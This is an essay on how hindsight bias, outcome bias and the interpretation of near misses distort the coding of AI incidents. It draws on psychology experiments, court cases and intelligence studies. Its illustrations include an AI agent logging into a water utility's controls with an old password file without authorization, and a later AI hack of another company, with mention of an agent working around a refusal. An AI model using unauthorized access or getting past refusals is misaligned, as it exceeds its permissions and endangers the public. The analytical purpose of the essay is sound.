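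The components of hindsight bias don't always change in the same direction. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, Groß and Bayen (2021) had 46 younger and 45 older adults imagine themselves in 16 everyday situations, such as a dentist appointment. Participants rated how foreseeable and how inevitable each outcome was, and gave their expectations. About 10 to 15 minutes later, they learned how each situation ended, rated it again and recalled their expectations. Their recalled expectations shifted toward the actual outcome by 7.2 points on a 100-point scale. Contrary to the usual bias, however, their foreseeability ratings fell by 12.6 points and their inevitability ratings by 8.5. Older adults showed more memory distortion than younger ones, but the other two components did not differ by age.

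Groß and Bayen think that the participants had trouble explaining the outcomes because the scenarios supplied no causes. Most participants also expected things to go well, and the ratings fell further after bad endings. The questions may also have contributed, because before the ending participants rated whether they knew how the situation would turn out, with no particular outcome specified. Someone who confidently expects a good dentist appointment and then hears that it went badly has good reason to lower that rating.

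For AI incidents, this result means one can't assume a fixed upward correction for hindsight. The direction of the bias probably depends on whether the coder has an explanation and on whose reputation is at stake. Roese and Vohs suggest people who felt in control of a bad outcome tend to say they couldn't have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it all along. An AI company's own report may therefore understate how recognizable a danger was, and an outside analyst may overstate it.

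### How large the effect is

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a mean d of 0.39. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 if the groups are of equal size. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a d of 0.39 means that a random person who knows the outcome will rate it as more probable than a random person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

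The bias in incident coding is probably somewhat smaller than that average. Both meta-analyses found larger effects in studies that used almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real-world events and case histories, which are much more like incident reports. They also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Studies that tried to reduce the bias did not show smaller effects on average, though particular methods may do better.

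It isn't clear that expertise reduces hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task. But according to Roese and Vohs, the later meta-analysis, which had more studies and a tighter definition of expertise, found no relation. A specialist in industrial control systems will understand the utility's note better than a journalist would, but may still overestimate what a specialist would have concluded from it in 2024.

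A small average shift can still change an entry, because "near miss" is a yes-or-no label. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that hindsight bias would change the decisions of between 0 percent of people and a maximum of 7 to 27 percent, depending on the task and the outcome information. It affects only people whose estimates are already close to the line between yes and no. Such borderline judgments are common with near misses. Few coders will disagree about whether the PocketOS database disappeared, but many could decide either way about the utility's login.

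### The flood experiment

The closest analogue to judging a past danger is an experiment in Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). One group of participants decided in advance whether a city should hire bridge tenders for the coming winter as a precaution against a river flood. Others acted as jurors after a flood and decided whether the city should have hired them. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24 percent of the first group favored the precaution, compared with 56.9 percent of the jurors, who also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood.

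That gap of about 33 points is larger than the highest figure in Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's estimate, so it isn't safe to assume the gap is that large everywhere. But the jurors' task was unusually similar to coding. They had to make a practical decision about risk on behalf of somebody who had faced it earlier, as a coder does when asking whether the utility should have treated its old password files as a danger. One large difference is that the flood happened, whereas the utility came to no harm. A harmless ending has its own effects on judgment, which may work in the opposite direction.

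Outside the laboratory, it can be reasonable to raise one's estimate of what people foresaw after learning the outcome. *Finding Error*, an analysis of legal fact-finding, describes a defendant who was in a position to know about a risk and now has reason not to be candid. The accident is then evidence about what the defendant believed, because accidents happen more often when the risk is high, and this defendant would have known if it was. An AI company that tested a model for months before releasing it could be in that position, but a water utility that received a finished agent and wrote one page about it mostly isn't. Fischhoff's students didn't have this reason to raise their estimates, since they were guessing the answers of people who had read the same short passage and were hiding nothing.

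### Why it happens

Roese and Vohs describe several processes, of which three matter most for coders. In one of them, people who learn an outcome fit it into what they already know. This strengthens the memories and associations that agree with the outcome, so they come to mind more easily than those that disagree. In an experiment they cite (Carli, 1999), participants read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it had ended in rape. A week later, those participants misremembered details of the encounter in ways that fitted the ending. This updating is automatic and mainly affects memory.

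Making sense of an outcome takes effort, because people look for a cause and build a story around it. The better the story, the more inevitable the outcome seems. A surprising outcome can also increase the bias, but only if people find an explanation for it, which fits the results of Groß and Bayen. Roese and Vohs summarize Dawes (1993) as arguing that people looking ahead can appreciate that many causes may lead to many outcomes, but when they look back from a known outcome, they notice only the causes that lead to it and forget about chance. Fischhoff similarly compared hindsight to solving a maze backwards from the exit, when a person may never notice the wrong turns.

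Hindsight bias is also stronger when an outcome is easy to explain, because people take that ease as a sign that the outcome was predictable. Researchers have shown this by asking participants for either two or ten explanations of what happened. Those who had the easy task of giving two showed more hindsight bias than those who struggled to find ten. The effect disappeared when the experimenters led participants to attribute the ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

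### When the known outcome is a later accident

Roese and Vohs give an example close to the analyst's problem. A physician looks at an X-ray that seems fine to the unaided eye. A later X-ray shows an unmistakable tumor, and a second physician, who has seen it, testifies that the first should have spotted the tumor in the earlier picture. An analyst who reads a 2024 note after the Hugging Face hack is also interpreting old evidence in light of new evidence. But both X-rays come from one patient, whereas the hack involved different models, a different company and a different network from those in the note.

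*Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation* (2023) reports that hindsight bias can arise when people learn facts about other items of the same kind. Participants estimated the populations of countries, learned the true figures for different countries, and then recalled their original estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. The same learning improved their estimates for new countries, so the bias seems to be a by-product of useful learning. However, these experiments concern memory for numbers, and a coder who made no earlier forecast has no estimate to misremember.

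None of the experiments described here tested people who judged an old event after learning of a later, separate accident, so the following rough account of how the mechanisms act on AI incident coding is an inference.

Updating would change which details of the utility's note stand out. After the hack, the analyst gives more weight to "used a password without authorization" because it fits a familiar pattern. The analyst may leave out "read settings for eleven minutes and changed none", which fits less well but is just as relevant to what the agent would have done next.

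Through sense-making, a coder would join the two events into one story, with the login as an early sign and the hack as its outcome. The near-harm test encourages this because it requires a chain of events. A coder in 2024 would have had to invent most of that chain, but a coder in 2026 can take one from the news, including a motive, a method and an ending, and may not notice that it involves a different model.

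The ease of imagining an outcome would probably matter most when the analyst is familiar with later capabilities. An analyst who works every day with a 2026 agent can easily picture an agent finding the dosing controls, testing a command and working around a refusal. If the analyst takes this ease, which comes from experience with the newer agent, as a sign that the 2024 agent would have done the same, they will raise their estimates of both the danger and how easily a manager could have recognized it at the time.

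A small bias of this kind can compound when the analyst estimates each barrier separately. The 2024 estimates for the utility's three barriers were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, which multiply to 0.001. Suppose that later knowledge doubles the odds of each failure, which is about the average multiple in Fischhoff's first experiment. The estimates rise to roughly 0.18, 0.33 and 0.095, and their product rises to about 0.0058, almost six times the original. If the analyst had estimated the total directly and doubled its odds, the result would have been only about 0.002. The doubling is an assumption here, because the outcomes in Fischhoff's experiment started at average probabilities between about 6 and 44 percent, and participants were told that they had happened.

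Some of this increase is justified. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows that the Gurkhas won two of four identical wars and then learns that they won a fifth. The judge should now put the Gurkhas' chances in such a war above 50 percent. A later AI accident can likewise be evidence that an earlier event was dangerous, to the extent that the two agents and their surroundings were alike. If the utility's agent ran on a model that later turned out to break into restricted systems whenever it had the chance, the analyst should certainly raise the 0.1 assigned to a dangerous change. The case for raising it is much weaker if only a distant successor of that model did so. Neither discovery is evidence about whether anyone could have recognized the danger in October 2024.

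Later accidents could also lower estimates of how dangerous an earlier event was. An incident in which an agent read some settings and got logged out may seem too trivial to code compared with one in which an agent hacked an outside company. Nobody has measured how often this happens among people who code AI incidents, or whether it offsets the upward effect. Given its mechanisms, hindsight bias is more likely to raise an estimate when the later accident closely resembles the earlier event, which is also when the analyst has the best reason to raise it.

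## Outcome bias and harmless endings

Outcome bias is the error of giving an outcome more weight than it deserves as evidence of how good or dangerous a past action was. An analyst who avoids hindsight bias and leaves the 2024 probabilities for the water utility's login unchanged can still misjudge the event because nobody was harmed. Outcome bias matters a great deal for near misses because all of them ended far better than they could have.

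### Outcome bias without hindsight bias

Suppose two water utilities run the same AI agent, and at each one the agent uses an old password file to log in without authorization. Before anyone knows the result, an engineer at each utility notes that such a login has a one in 1,000 chance of poisoning the town. At the first utility, the session ends and the water is fine. At the second, the agent raises a chemical dose, the alarms fail, and hundreds of people fall ill.

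A coder reads both files in 2026 and accepts one in 1,000 as the right probability for both, but calls the first utility's handling of passwords a minor lapse and the second's reckless. This is outcome bias, because the two utilities did the same thing and ran the same risk. It is not hindsight bias, because knowing the ending did not change the coder's probability. The coder should record different amounts of harm, but should reach the same verdict on the conduct and give the same answer to whether the login was dangerous.

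An outcome can be fair evidence of a decision's quality when the decision maker may have known more than the person judging the decision, as a defendant in a negligence case may have. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ruled out that possibility by giving participants everything the decision maker knew, including the probabilities, so the outcome was no longer evidence of the decision's quality.

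### Experiments with stated probabilities

In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. Either the man or his physician chose the operation. The students read each case twice, far apart in the sequence, once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one.

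Across all the cases, decisions with good endings scored 0.70 points higher on average than identical decisions with bad endings. This difference probably understates the effect, because many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided the memory problem by showing each participant only one version. They chose their main analyses in advance, recruited 707 people online and kept 692 after exclusions. The table gives the average ratings of the bypass decision in both experiments.

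| Who decided | Success, 1988 | Death, 1988 | Success, 2023 | Failure, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In the replication, the difference was 1.10 standard deviations for physicians and 0.77 for patients. Both are well above the 0.39 average that Guilbault and colleagues found for hindsight bias, although a single scenario is a weak basis for comparing the two biases in general.

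Participants who said outcomes should not count still rated successful decisions higher, so a belief that outcomes ought to count may not fully explain the higher ratings. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students about this, and seven said outcomes should not count but still rated the successful decisions higher. Four of the eight said they had not taken outcomes into account, but all four had, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. The online participants mostly thought they should consider the outcome, averaging more than 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 said they should not, and those 44 also rated success higher, at 1.71 against 0.96.

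A coding guide that clearly tells coders to ignore the ending might stop those who weigh it because they think they should. Others will agree with the instruction and still let the ending affect their judgment.

Baron and Hershey got a cleaner test from money gambles, because people judging a medical case can always suspect that the doctor knew something more. Participants judged a man who could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

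The ratings also changed with what would have happened if the man had chosen differently. When he took the safe $200, his choice scored 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. This result is especially relevant to coders because coding a near miss means judging an outcome that didn't occur. A 2026 teardown showing that the dosing controller would have accepted any command may make the utility's 2024 decisions look worse than they were, even though nobody at the utility had seen the teardown when making them.

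In another of their experiments, students showed outcome bias despite having a good reason to judge the other way. They imagined a classmate choosing between an ordinary deck of cards and a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards, where a red card won both of them $20. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck, then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, and less sense after a red one. So the switch was a better choice when the classmate had lost the first draw. But when the classmate won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

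Part of the explanation may be that knowing the outcome draws people's attention to the arguments that fit it, much as Fischhoff found with the relevance of facts. Baron and Hershey had 41 people rate the importance of arguments for and against each medical decision. When physicians made the decisions about surgery, people gave more weight to the arguments in favor, relative to those against, if the outcome was good. Baron and Hershey found no such effect when the patient decided or when the choice was about a diagnostic test, and they could not explain why.

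Neither the original experiments nor the replication included a group that read no ending. The gap between success and failure could therefore arise because success makes a decision look better, because failure makes it look worse, or both. This matters for near misses because, if only failure has an effect, a harmless ending doesn't change a coder's judgment, and there is no reason to expect coders to overlook near misses.

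### Identical care, different endings

Professionals who review real work show a similar pattern. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anesthetic had injured a patient, temporarily or permanently. For each case they wrote a second version, identical except for a plausible injury of the opposite severity. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, whether the care had been appropriate. Severity significantly affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28.

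These reviewers had no written criteria and relied on their own sense of reasonable practice, much like a coder given a column headed "near miss of catastrophe" with no definition. They also had no stated probabilities, so some of the 31 points may be due to hindsight bias, if a permanent injury made the danger seem easier to foresee.

Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) studied the question in hospital incident investigations in *Investigators are human too*. Their 212 participants were 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 people with expertise in patient safety, so most were not investigators. Each read about three incidents (a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose) and what an investigation had found. One incident ended in little or no harm, one in severe harm and one in death, and the researchers varied which incident had which outcome. The table gives average ratings on a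 scale from 1 to 5.

| Judgment | No or low harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff were responsible | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| The incident was avoidable | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| An investigation is important | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |

Raters assigned more responsibility when the ending was worse, but the mildest and worst endings differed by only about a quarter of a point. The type of rater made a much larger difference, with the public's average a full point higher than that of the experts without a clinical background. The ending still affected experts. Six of the 41 experts chose a punitive recommendation when the patient was unharmed or nearly so, and ten did when the patient died.

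Participants rated the incident about equally avoidable, and highly so, however it ended. If worse endings had made the incident seem more foreseeable, avoidability ratings should have risen along with responsibility ratings. They didn't, which suggests that the extra blame was mostly outcome bias. Hindsight bias may still have raised all the avoidability ratings equally, as Lea and colleagues suggest but did not test. In every version, participants knew that the patient had fallen or received the wrong dose, and had read an investigation's account of why. Similarly, an analyst coding an AI incident knows that the agent logged in, whether or not the water was poisoned, and the login may seem easy to prevent for that reason alone.

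The ending had its largest effect on whether people wanted an investigation. That effect could easily shape near-miss records before any coder sees them. A poisoned town would have led to an official inquiry, with engineers' testimony and a full log of the agent's commands. The harmless login led to a one-page note, and if a coder finds little evidence of danger in it, that may be only because the incident was barely investigated.

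### One patient, three endings

The experiments above compare people who read different endings. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, instead followed doctors' views before and after they learned an ending. Focus groups in North West England and North Wales discussed a psychiatric case, drawn from a published homicide investigation, without knowing how it ended. Halfway through the session, the facilitators told each group that the patient had died by suicide, killed somebody, or been involved in no adverse incident.

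After hearing how the case ended, the doctors appraised it differently and built stories to explain the ending, though they still favored the same plans for managing the patient. Those who heard of a homicide pointed to passages about risk to others that they had overlooked earlier, while those who heard that nothing bad had happened saw the original management plan far more favorably. These results are preliminary and come from a sample of 10, and group discussion alone can change opinions. Still, they suggest that a harmless ending has its own effect, which the experiments on bypass surgery couldn't establish.

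The outcome can also determine whether a case enters the statistics. Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, describe a 48-year-old woman who came to an emergency room with abdominal pain. The physician considered a bowel obstruction, discussed it with her, and agreed to try a constipation medicine first, which spared her a scan. She came back the next day with an obstruction and needed surgery. Zwaan and Singh write that most people would have called this good practice if the problem had been constipation. Given the actual outcome, a panel of experts debated whether it was a diagnostic error. They concluded that the answer depended on how likely the obstruction had been on the first day and how urgently it would have needed treatment.

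If the physician had been careless and the woman had turned out to have constipation, probably nobody would have debated the case. Reviewers seldom see bad decisions that end harmlessly. In AI incidents, those are the near misses the analyst is trying to count.

### How people read a near miss

In *Lessons learned in blood*, Tinsley (2023) asks why organizations so often fail to use near misses to prevent disasters. Many man-made disasters, perhaps most, follow earlier events in which only luck prevented serious harm. Poor leadership explains some of the failures to learn, but Tinsley also blames more basic psychology.

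The evidence for this comes largely from experiments by Robin Dillon and Tinsley at Georgetown University. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They largely treated the near miss as a success, rating its manager similarly to the successful one and both significantly higher than the one who failed. Of the experiments described here, this is the closest to near-miss coding, because participants were judging a past event in which luck had prevented a failure.

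Dillon and Tinsley then found that participants who had information about a near miss chose a riskier option than participants without it. They seemed to feel safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suspect that the feeling comes from associations in memory, while the estimate comes from applying rules. The coder of the two utilities similarly kept the same probability but changed the verdict with the ending. If AI incident coders behave like this, asking them to write down an escalation probability may reduce the error, because the feeling of safety has more room to influence a label such as "minor".

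A harmless ending can justify some extra confidence, to the extent that it is evidence of safety. But in the experiments, a near miss is an event that chance kept from becoming a disaster, and good luck in one event does little to make the next one safer.

*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) presented people with a hurricane threat and varied what they knew about earlier storms. Unlike the earlier bypass experiments, it included a comparison group that learned nothing about earlier storms. People who learned of an earlier near miss with no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people in that group. Participants' general optimism varied with the kind of near miss they had read about and helped explain their choices, but their appetite for risk did not vary.

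The effect depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, distinguished near misses that people see as disasters that did not occur from those they see as disasters that almost happened. The first interpretation led people to underestimate later danger and take more risk, while the second counteracted this and encouraged precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a house, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

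Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes "resilient" from "vulnerable" near misses and notes that the same event can usually be read either way. A hurricane that weakens just before landfall may show that the city is safe (resilient) or that it was lucky (vulnerable). Reminders of the harm that nearly occurred make the vulnerable reading more likely. The distinction also seems to affect which events people report. Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, found that near misses in radiation oncology, which contain cues of both resilience and vulnerability, are not all processed and reported equally.

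Research on real storms has found weaker effects. Dillon describes a study by Dow and Cutter of evacuations in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and Hurricane Fran later threatened it. Dow and Cutter found no evidence of a "cry wolf" effect. Having evacuated unnecessarily for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. A false alarm is not quite the same as a narrow escape, but the finding is a reason not to treat the size of the laboratory effects as typical.

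For AI incidents, how a coder interprets the ending may depend on who wrote the source. The utility might write "access ended automatically, no settings changed", which suggests the system worked. A newspaper could report the same facts as an AI agent spending eleven minutes inside a town's water controls. A coder with only the utility's account would probably be slower to see a near miss. The column heading may matter too, since "near miss of catastrophe" suggests a disaster that almost happened. Nobody in these experiments coded old incidents from documents, so this is an extrapolation.

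### Two errors in opposite directions

If a harmless ending makes an event look safer, coders will leave out some real near misses. Knowledge of later events mostly has the opposite effect, leading coders to include some events that were never very dangerous. A later accident reminds the coder of the harm the earlier event might have caused, so a resilient near miss now looks like a vulnerable one. It also supplies a story that strengthens hindsight bias.

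To see how the two errors combine, suppose the rule is to enter "near miss of catastrophe" when the probability of escalation is at least one in 1,000. Suppose also that a harmless ending leads coders to halve their estimate of that probability, and a similar later accident leads them to triple it.

An event with a true probability of 0.0012 belongs in the column. A coder in 2024 treats the probability as 0.0006 and leaves the event out. By 2026 a similar accident has happened, and another coder treats the probability as 0.0018 and includes the event. The second coder is right, but only because one error outweighed the other. An event with a true probability of 0.0008 does not belong in the column. The 2024 coder treats its probability as 0.0004 and correctly leaves it out, but the 2026 coder treats it as 0.0012 and wrongly includes it. Both entries change from "no" to "yes" although nobody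 has learned anything new about either event.

The table compares how each event ended with what happened afterwards. It includes events that did some harm, because an incident that injures three people can still be a near miss of a catastrophe.

| Ending | Nothing similar happens later | A similar, worse accident happens later |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | Danger understated, near misses left out (direct evidence from other fields) | Errors in opposite directions, with overstatement likely if the events look alike (inference) |
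| Some harm, short of catastrophe | Blame overstated, and probably danger too (direct evidence from other fields) | Both errors upward, so the largest overstatement (inference) |

The evidence on harmless events with no later parallel comes from the manager ratings and the hurricane experiment. The evidence on harmful events comes from the surgery, anesthesia and hospital studies, which mostly measured blame or the quality of a decision. The flood experiment best supports extending those findings to judgments of danger, because knowing of the flood also raised estimates of its probability, but none of these studies had participants code AI incidents.

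Both entries for a similar later accident are inferences, because none of these experiments combined an event's own ending with news of a separate accident. The two errors may not multiply as they do in the invented example. A vivid later accident could lead the coder to nearly ignore the harmless ending, or could make the earlier event look trivial by comparison.

The errors can't be expected to cancel out across a whole database, because they don't affect the same events equally. Every near miss that ended without harm is exposed to the downward error, but only those that resemble a later accident or a later AI capability also get the upward error from later knowledge. The utility's login is one of these, because it resembles the famous Hugging Face hack. Suppose that in the same month a hospital's AI system dropped the allergy warnings from its discharge papers for a weekend, and by luck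 no patient who went home had a serious allergy. If no similar failure has made the news since, an analyst in 2026 may well code that event as a software bug. A database coded this way could contain the right number of near misses overall but too many break-ins by AI agents and too few events of other kinds.

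## What makes a danger recognizable at the time

A coder who has avoided hindsight bias and outcome bias still has to decide whether anyone could have recognized in October 2024 that the water utility's login was dangerous. The answer depends on who the coder assumes was looking and what information that person had. Coders can choose among several standards, and the same event may meet one but not another.

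### Four standards

The simplest standard is that somebody actually recognized the danger, though recognition comes in degrees. *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020) distinguishes officials who never considered a threat from those who thought it very unlikely and those who thought it possible but unlikely. An operator who wrote "I suppose it could have changed the dosing, but I doubt it" recognized a possibility but saw little danger.

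One person in an organization may also recognize a danger that its decision-makers do not. In *Beyond the binary*, Ikani (2025) rates a warning separately on the quality of its analysis, whether it reached the decision-makers, and how receptive they were. If the operator's email was right but the duty manager never opened it, the utility's management did not recognize the danger even though the operator did.

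The remaining standards concern what an observer could have recognized, whether or not anyone did. Under the participants' standard, a danger is recognizable if a competent observer would have identified it from the information the people involved had. Under the public standard, the observer has everything published by the judgment date. Under the in-principle standard, a danger is recognizable if it followed from all the information in existence, however scattered that information was and however long the reasoning would have taken.

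Suppose the manufacturer's website had the 2022 manual, which warned that the dosing controller didn't check commands, but the utility had never downloaded it. Suppose also that the one-page note never left the utility.

| Observer in October 2024 | Information | Was the danger recognizable? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty manager | The note | No, it looks like a password problem |
| Specialist in industrial control systems | Everything in the utility's files | Only if the standard expects the specialist to look up the manual |
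| The same specialist | Everything public | Only in general terms, because nothing public showed that an agent had logged in |
| A perfect reasoner | The files, the manual and every other document | Yes |

Participants and the public each have information the other lacks, so the public standard is not simply a more demanding version of the participants' standard. For example, after the Arab uprisings of 2010 and 2011, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service called them unpredictable because none of the organizations that hold the secrets had foreseen them. But Ikani and colleagues report that Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, thought the agency had relied too much on a handful of the region's leaders and had neglected what people were writing on social media.

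The in-principle standard is too lenient for most purposes, because somebody could have worked out nearly any danger. It is mainly useful for showing that a danger was not recognizable, since nobody could have identified a danger that a perfect reasoner with every document could not.

A "competent observer" is imaginary, so coders can easily give that observer their own opinions. Friedman and Zeckhauser, who study foreign policy decisions, suggest a firmer comparison, which they call relative foresight. They ask how well decision makers anticipated the consequences of their choices compared with other people who had similar information but held different views. If three other utilities had read similar notes and two had locked their controllers, that would be good evidence the danger was recognizable. The comparison is less useful when everyone missed the danger, since a whole industry can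 overlook what a competent person should have seen.

The standard should depend on how the coding will be used. Someone judging the utility's conduct needs the participants' standard, while a forecaster asking whether outside researchers will get any warning of the next event needs the public one. Coding a danger as "recognizable" is of little use to either unless the coder also records the observer and the information available to them.

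### Reasonable foreseeability in law

Courts decide whether a defendant was negligent by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, which is close to the participants' standard. Roese and Vohs note that the law treats knowledge gained later as irrelevant to judging past conduct.

In October 1947, a spinal anesthetic paralyzed two patients, Roe and Woolley, at a hospital in Chesterfield, England. The hospital stored the glass ampoules of anesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. By the time the case reached the Court of Appeal in 1954, doctors knew of this danger, but the court found no negligence because the staff could not reasonably have known of it in 1947. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles".

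A coder should also name the specific danger before asking who could have recognized it, because people can foresee one kind of harm without being able to foresee another. In an English case from 1964, a factory worker let a cement lid slip into a cauldron of very hot liquid. Shortly afterwards, water in the lid turned to steam, and the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The court accepted that people could have foreseen a splash, but the injured man lost because nobody had known that such a lid could cause an eruption. Likewise, the utility's staff may have foreseen that an old password file could expose maintenance records, but that doesn't show that they could have foreseen a poisoning.

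Coders should be careful about borrowing the rest of the legal idea. A court judges what the defendant ought to have done, but coding a danger as "recognizable" doesn't imply that anyone was at fault. A reasonable person may foresee a risk and still ignore it because it is tiny or very costly to prevent. The legal rule also doesn't by itself stop jurors from applying it with hindsight, as the flood experiment showed.

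### The argument from past warnings

An analyst who wants to show that an old danger was recognizable will often look for warnings. Laid out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Before the judgment date, people gave warnings.
2. The warnings described this danger.
3. So the danger was recognizable.

Suppose that in 2026 the analyst finds a 2023 article predicting that AI agents would use stored passwords to get into industrial control systems. That establishes the first premise, though perhaps too easily, because the analyst searched with words that the Hugging Face hack had made familiar. A reader in 2024 would have had no particular reason to choose them. The second premise also looks true, since the article describes the utility's login quite well.

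The conclusion still doesn't follow unless an observer in 2024 had reason to take this warning more seriously than the others at the time. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of the attack on Pearl Harbor is the best-known study of how that condition can fail. Wohlstetter separated signals, which point to a particular danger, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them.

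In late 1941, American officials had plenty of signals and expected Japan to attack soon. They could list the likely British and Dutch targets, but they did not expect an attack on Hawaii. Stanford University Press's summary of Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* describes signals scattered among several government agencies. Some got lost among signs that Japan would move south or into Siberia, bureaucracy slowed others, and secrecy rules kept some from circulating. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter in the 9/11 Commission's report, quotes Wohlstetter's remark that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, when everyone knows which disaster it pointed to.

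Wohlstetter's account doesn't prove that the attack on Pearl Harbor was unrecognizable. A competent analyst with all the intelligence might have seen it coming, but that intelligence would have included the reports about Siberia. A fair test of whether a danger was recognizable has to include the noise along with the signals, so someone looking back can't run that test using only the warnings that came true.

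#### Warnings that came to nothing

Suppose specialists published 60 warnings about AI agents in the year before the utility's login, all equally specific and well argued, and three came true. If nothing in the texts set those three apart, a reader in 2024 should have given each warning about a one in 20 chance of coming true.

A danger can be recognizable even when most warnings about it are false. A one in 20 chance of a poisoned town is serious, so a reader who ignored all 60 warnings because most would prove false would have reasoned badly. False warnings lower the probability that an observer should have assigned to the danger, and the coder then has to compare that probability with the threshold for the label.

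Counting false warnings also takes care. A warning may come to nothing because it was wrong, because somebody acted on it, or because everyone got lucky. In the last two cases it may have described a real danger, and some of those events would be near misses. People at the time couldn't always tell these cases apart either. According to Ikani and colleagues, Western governments hesitated to believe Georgia's account of Russian intentions in 2008, partly because Georgia had a reputation for raising false alarms.

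Ikani finds that research on strategic surprise concentrates on isolated failures, in which the disaster happened and somebody had usually warned of it. Published case studies of this kind can't show how often similar warnings were wrong.

#### Vague warnings

A vague warning is more likely to come true, but it gives the reader less information. *Foresight — and Hindsight*, a selection of passages from the 9/11 Commission's report, describes a July 1995 US intelligence estimate that predicted terrorist attacks in the United States. Its list of vulnerable targets included the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street, power grids, sports arenas and civil aviation in general. The estimate was right, and it is good evidence that the danger of an attack on American soil was recognizable. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could have recognized the plan to fly hijacked airliners into buildings,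 because a bomb in a stadium would have confirmed the estimate just as well.

A 2023 warning that "AI agents could threaten critical infrastructure" also fits many outcomes. It fits the utility's login, but it would also fit a blackout or a week of wrong water bills. An analyst can check a warning by listing the other outcomes that would have led them to quote it. If the list is long, the warning supports only the general claim that this type of danger was recognizable.

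Vague probabilities cause a similar problem. Ikani and colleagues give the example of the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Advisers gave the plan a "fair chance", meaning about one in three, but a reader can easily take that phrase to mean "likely". A coder who finds "a real risk" in a 2024 email can't reliably tell whether the writer meant one in 10 or one in 10,000.

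### How well contemporaries judged importance

Counting false warnings requires records of everything that people flagged at the time, and such records are rare. In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) used a substitute, 1,952,029 US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979, most of them about routine business. They scored how important each cable seemed at the time using 22 labels that officials had attached to cables, such as the level of secrecy or a mark for the attention of the president or secretary of state. They measured its importance in retrospect by whether the department's historians had later chosen it for the official published record of US foreign policy. The historians chose 1,723 cables, or 0.09 percent.

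The study tested an argument by the philosopher Arthur Danto. Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened so far and can reason about it without limit. He argued that even this chronicler could not know which events future historians will find significant, because that depends on events that haven't happened yet. To approximate the chronicler, Risi and colleagues trained a statistical model on the cables from 1973 to 1978, including their topics, and on the historians' choices for those years. They then applied the model and the officials' score to 321,654 cables from 1979, of which the historians had chosen 168.

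| | Officials' labels | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables flagged as important | 770 | 200 |
| Flagged cables that historians chose | 17 | 27 |
| Share of flags that were right | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Share of the 168 chosen cables that were flagged | 10% | 16% |

A cable that officials flagged was roughly 40 times as likely as a random cable to be among the 168 that the historians chose. But a random cable had only about a 0.05 percent chance, so about 98 percent of the flags were still wrong. The flags also missed nine out of ten of the cables that the historians wanted. These figures slightly overstate how well both methods worked, because the researchers set each cutoff to give the best balance of the two kinds of error on the same cables they used for testing.

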